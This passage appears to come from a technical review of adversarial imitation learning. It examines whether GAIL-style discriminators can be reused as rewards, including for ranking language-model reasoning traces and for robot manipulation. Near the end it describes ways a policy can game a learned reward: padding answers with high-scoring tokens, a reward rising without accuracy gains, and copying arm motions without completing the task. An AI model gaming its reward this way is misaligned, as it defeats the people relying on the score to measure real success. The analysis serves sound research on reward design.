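Xu and colleagues examined why starting GAIL-like training from a cloned policy brings little benefit. They attribute this to the reward, which usually starts out random and so pushes a good clone in arbitrary directions. On eight simulated control tasks, pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining the reward as well made learning faster and more stable. The experiments used three random seeds per method.

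However, the reward kept changing during the adversarial training that followed, so this was not a test of a frozen reward. The theory also does not cover an agent starting from scratch. Its error bound depends on the largest ratio, over all states, of the clone's visits to the expert's. This ratio can be small if the clone stays close to the expert's route, but a random agent soon reaches states that the expert never visits.

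The log-probability does little to guide such an agent in those states. The clone's action probabilities add up to one in every state, so with two actions at least one has a reward of −0.693 or higher. If the clone is confident about an action in a state the expert never visited, a new agent can take that action with almost no penalty. The frozen reward would also contain the expert's values for the old environment, so it would have the same difficulty with changed dynamics as state-action AIRL.

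### Ranking answers from language models

Scoring finished behaviour is easier than training a new agent on a reward, because finished behaviour cannot adapt to exploit the score. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a discriminator on expert reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer, and then used its scores to choose among a language model's new answers. They call the method R-AIRL, although its discriminator, unlike AIRL's, does not contain the imitator's probabilities.

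The discriminator scores tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the reward takes the log-odds form. Fanconi and colleagues compared versions that score only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason).

The most important change from GAIL is the labelling. Labelling all expert traces 1 and all model traces 0 encourages the discriminator to recognise writing style. Fanconi and colleagues instead gave a positive label to any model trace that reached the same answer as the expert. The negative examples were traces with different answers and expert traces with errors inserted.

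With these labels, D estimates roughly whether the reasoning leads to the expert's answer, rather than the probability that the expert wrote the trace. It therefore does not have to approach 1/2 as the model improves, because the additional correct traces become positive examples and the corrupted expert traces still provide negative ones. But on questions with one right answer, agreement with a correct expert is almost the same as an answer key, which a plain GAIL discriminator does not have.

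The training procedure included several safeguards. The discriminator trained alone for 250 steps and then received three updates for every update of the language model. It drew examples from the 50 most recent batches to limit forgetting, and the program capped extreme rewards. Caps made little difference in a separate test with a smaller model, where accuracy was 58% without a cap and 52% to 58% with various caps. Fanconi and colleagues also kept the version of each model that answered the most validation questions correctly, so they decided when to stop partly by using the right answers.

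They generated 16 answers per question and selected the one with the highest average score. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of language model, task and scoring density. The largest improvement was from 38.4% to 55.7% on school mathematics, but training on per-token rewards had damaged that model, and ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's traces gave 70.1% without any ranking. Several of the smaller gains are well within the margin of error.

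A better test of reuse is to rank answers from models that never trained on the discriminator's reward. Fanconi and colleagues ran this test with models fine-tuned only on the expert's traces. The results below are for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, on school mathematics, using the discriminator that scores only the last token.

| How the answer is chosen from 16 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 70.1% |
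| Highest discriminator score | 81.4% |
| Most common answer | 85.7% |
| Most common answer, with votes weighted by score | 86.5% |

The discriminator clearly passes the test of scoring another agent's behaviour, but choosing the most common answer requires no discriminator and often works better. With 16 answers, choosing the most common one beat choosing the highest-scoring one in 13 of the 18 combinations tested on school mathematics and MMLU-Pro. Weighting the votes by the discriminator's score improved on a plain vote in 15 of the 18, usually slightly. The discriminator is most useful when there are only two answers, because a vote cannot settle a disagreement between them.

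Discriminators trained on one task also helped to rank answers on another. Ranking improved in all 18 combinations of discriminator and task, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. However, all four results for discriminators trained on medical questions and used on the other two tasks are identical to the same-task results, which may be a copying error. The other eight cross-task gains lie between 3.0 and 10.1 points, so the discriminators appear to have learned something general about sound reasoning.

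### How much of this a plain discriminator could do

Fanconi and colleagues came close to testing GAIL's labels in one of their comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics without using agreement with the expert's answer, then added their changes one at a time.

| Labels and negative examples | Accuracy after training | Gain from ranking | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
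| No answer agreement | 31% | +4 points | 62% |
| Answer agreement | 56% | +8 points | 77% |
| Answer agreement and corrupted arithmetic signs | 56% | +18 points | 85% |

The last column shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The discriminator without answer agreement reached 62%, so it still ranked behaviour usefully. It probably helped that the discriminator had trained on many past versions of the model and that the model was still far from matching the expert. In the one-state example, too, the scores from the early imitators ranked the two actions correctly. But the score's correlation with correctness was only 0.18, compared with 0.54 after the improvements, so most of the discriminator's usefulness came from the better labels.

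The scores were also partly interpretable to a person. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the score from one token to the next. With the discriminator based on Llama3.1-8B, the drop was within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, against about 12% by chance. The best published figure, 86.1%, allows a distance of seven tokens, for which chance gives 56%. The inserted errors were changed numbers and arithmetic signs, which were also among the discriminator's negative training examples, so it may be harder for it to locate unfamiliar kinds of error.

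Scoring every token made training less reliable. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the last token, but 38.4% when it scored every token. In some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy did not. Fanconi and colleagues think the discriminator's mistakes have more effect when it scores every token.

Per-token scores could also change the length of answers. Summing them would increase the total with each extra token whose D is above 1/2, which is a form of survival bias. Fanconi and colleagues average the scores instead, so length alone does not raise the reward. Padding an answer with high-scoring tokens still can. For example, an answer of 100 tokens with an average score of 0.5 would rise to an average of 1.0 if the model added 50 tokens that scored 2 each. Fanconi and colleagues do not report answer lengths before or after training, so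 it is unknown whether this happened.

### The missing test of a plain GAIL discriminator

None of these three studies froze a plain GAIL discriminator and trained a new agent from scratch on its score alone, which would be the most direct experiment. Fu and colleagues reran GAIL's old policy, Ni and colleagues used the discriminator as a hint, and *ASE* kept the low-level policy. The theory and the evidence from related methods suggest that the new agent would usually do badly, but these experiments do not measure how badly.

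Such an experiment would need careful controls, because a discriminator's high accuracy does not show that it is worth keeping. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter robot policy to put objects on a plate, using a discriminator that compared its movements with a teacher's. In an early version, the discriminator distinguished the two with an accuracy of 0.998, but the policy's success rate was 25.4%, slightly below its initial 26.2%. They updated the discriminator throughout training, so they did not test reuse.

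Failure to learn does not prove that a reward is bad, either. A later version of the discriminator did not improve the policy when the policy's learning rate was 0.000002. With the same discriminator design and a learning rate 25 times as high, the policy reached 68.8%, and the best run reached 76.6%. Zhu and Wang caution that these runs also differed in other ways, but a researcher who tried only the low learning rate could have blamed the discriminator. A random reward can also look useful. When the reward was pure noise, success during training peaked at 42%. Zhu and Wang measured this with randomly sampled actions, so it is hard to compare with the other figures.

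The discriminator in the successful runs received only the positions of the arm's eight joints, with no information about the object or the plate. An agent trained from scratch on a frozen copy could therefore earn a high score by moving its arm as the teacher does, without picking anything up.
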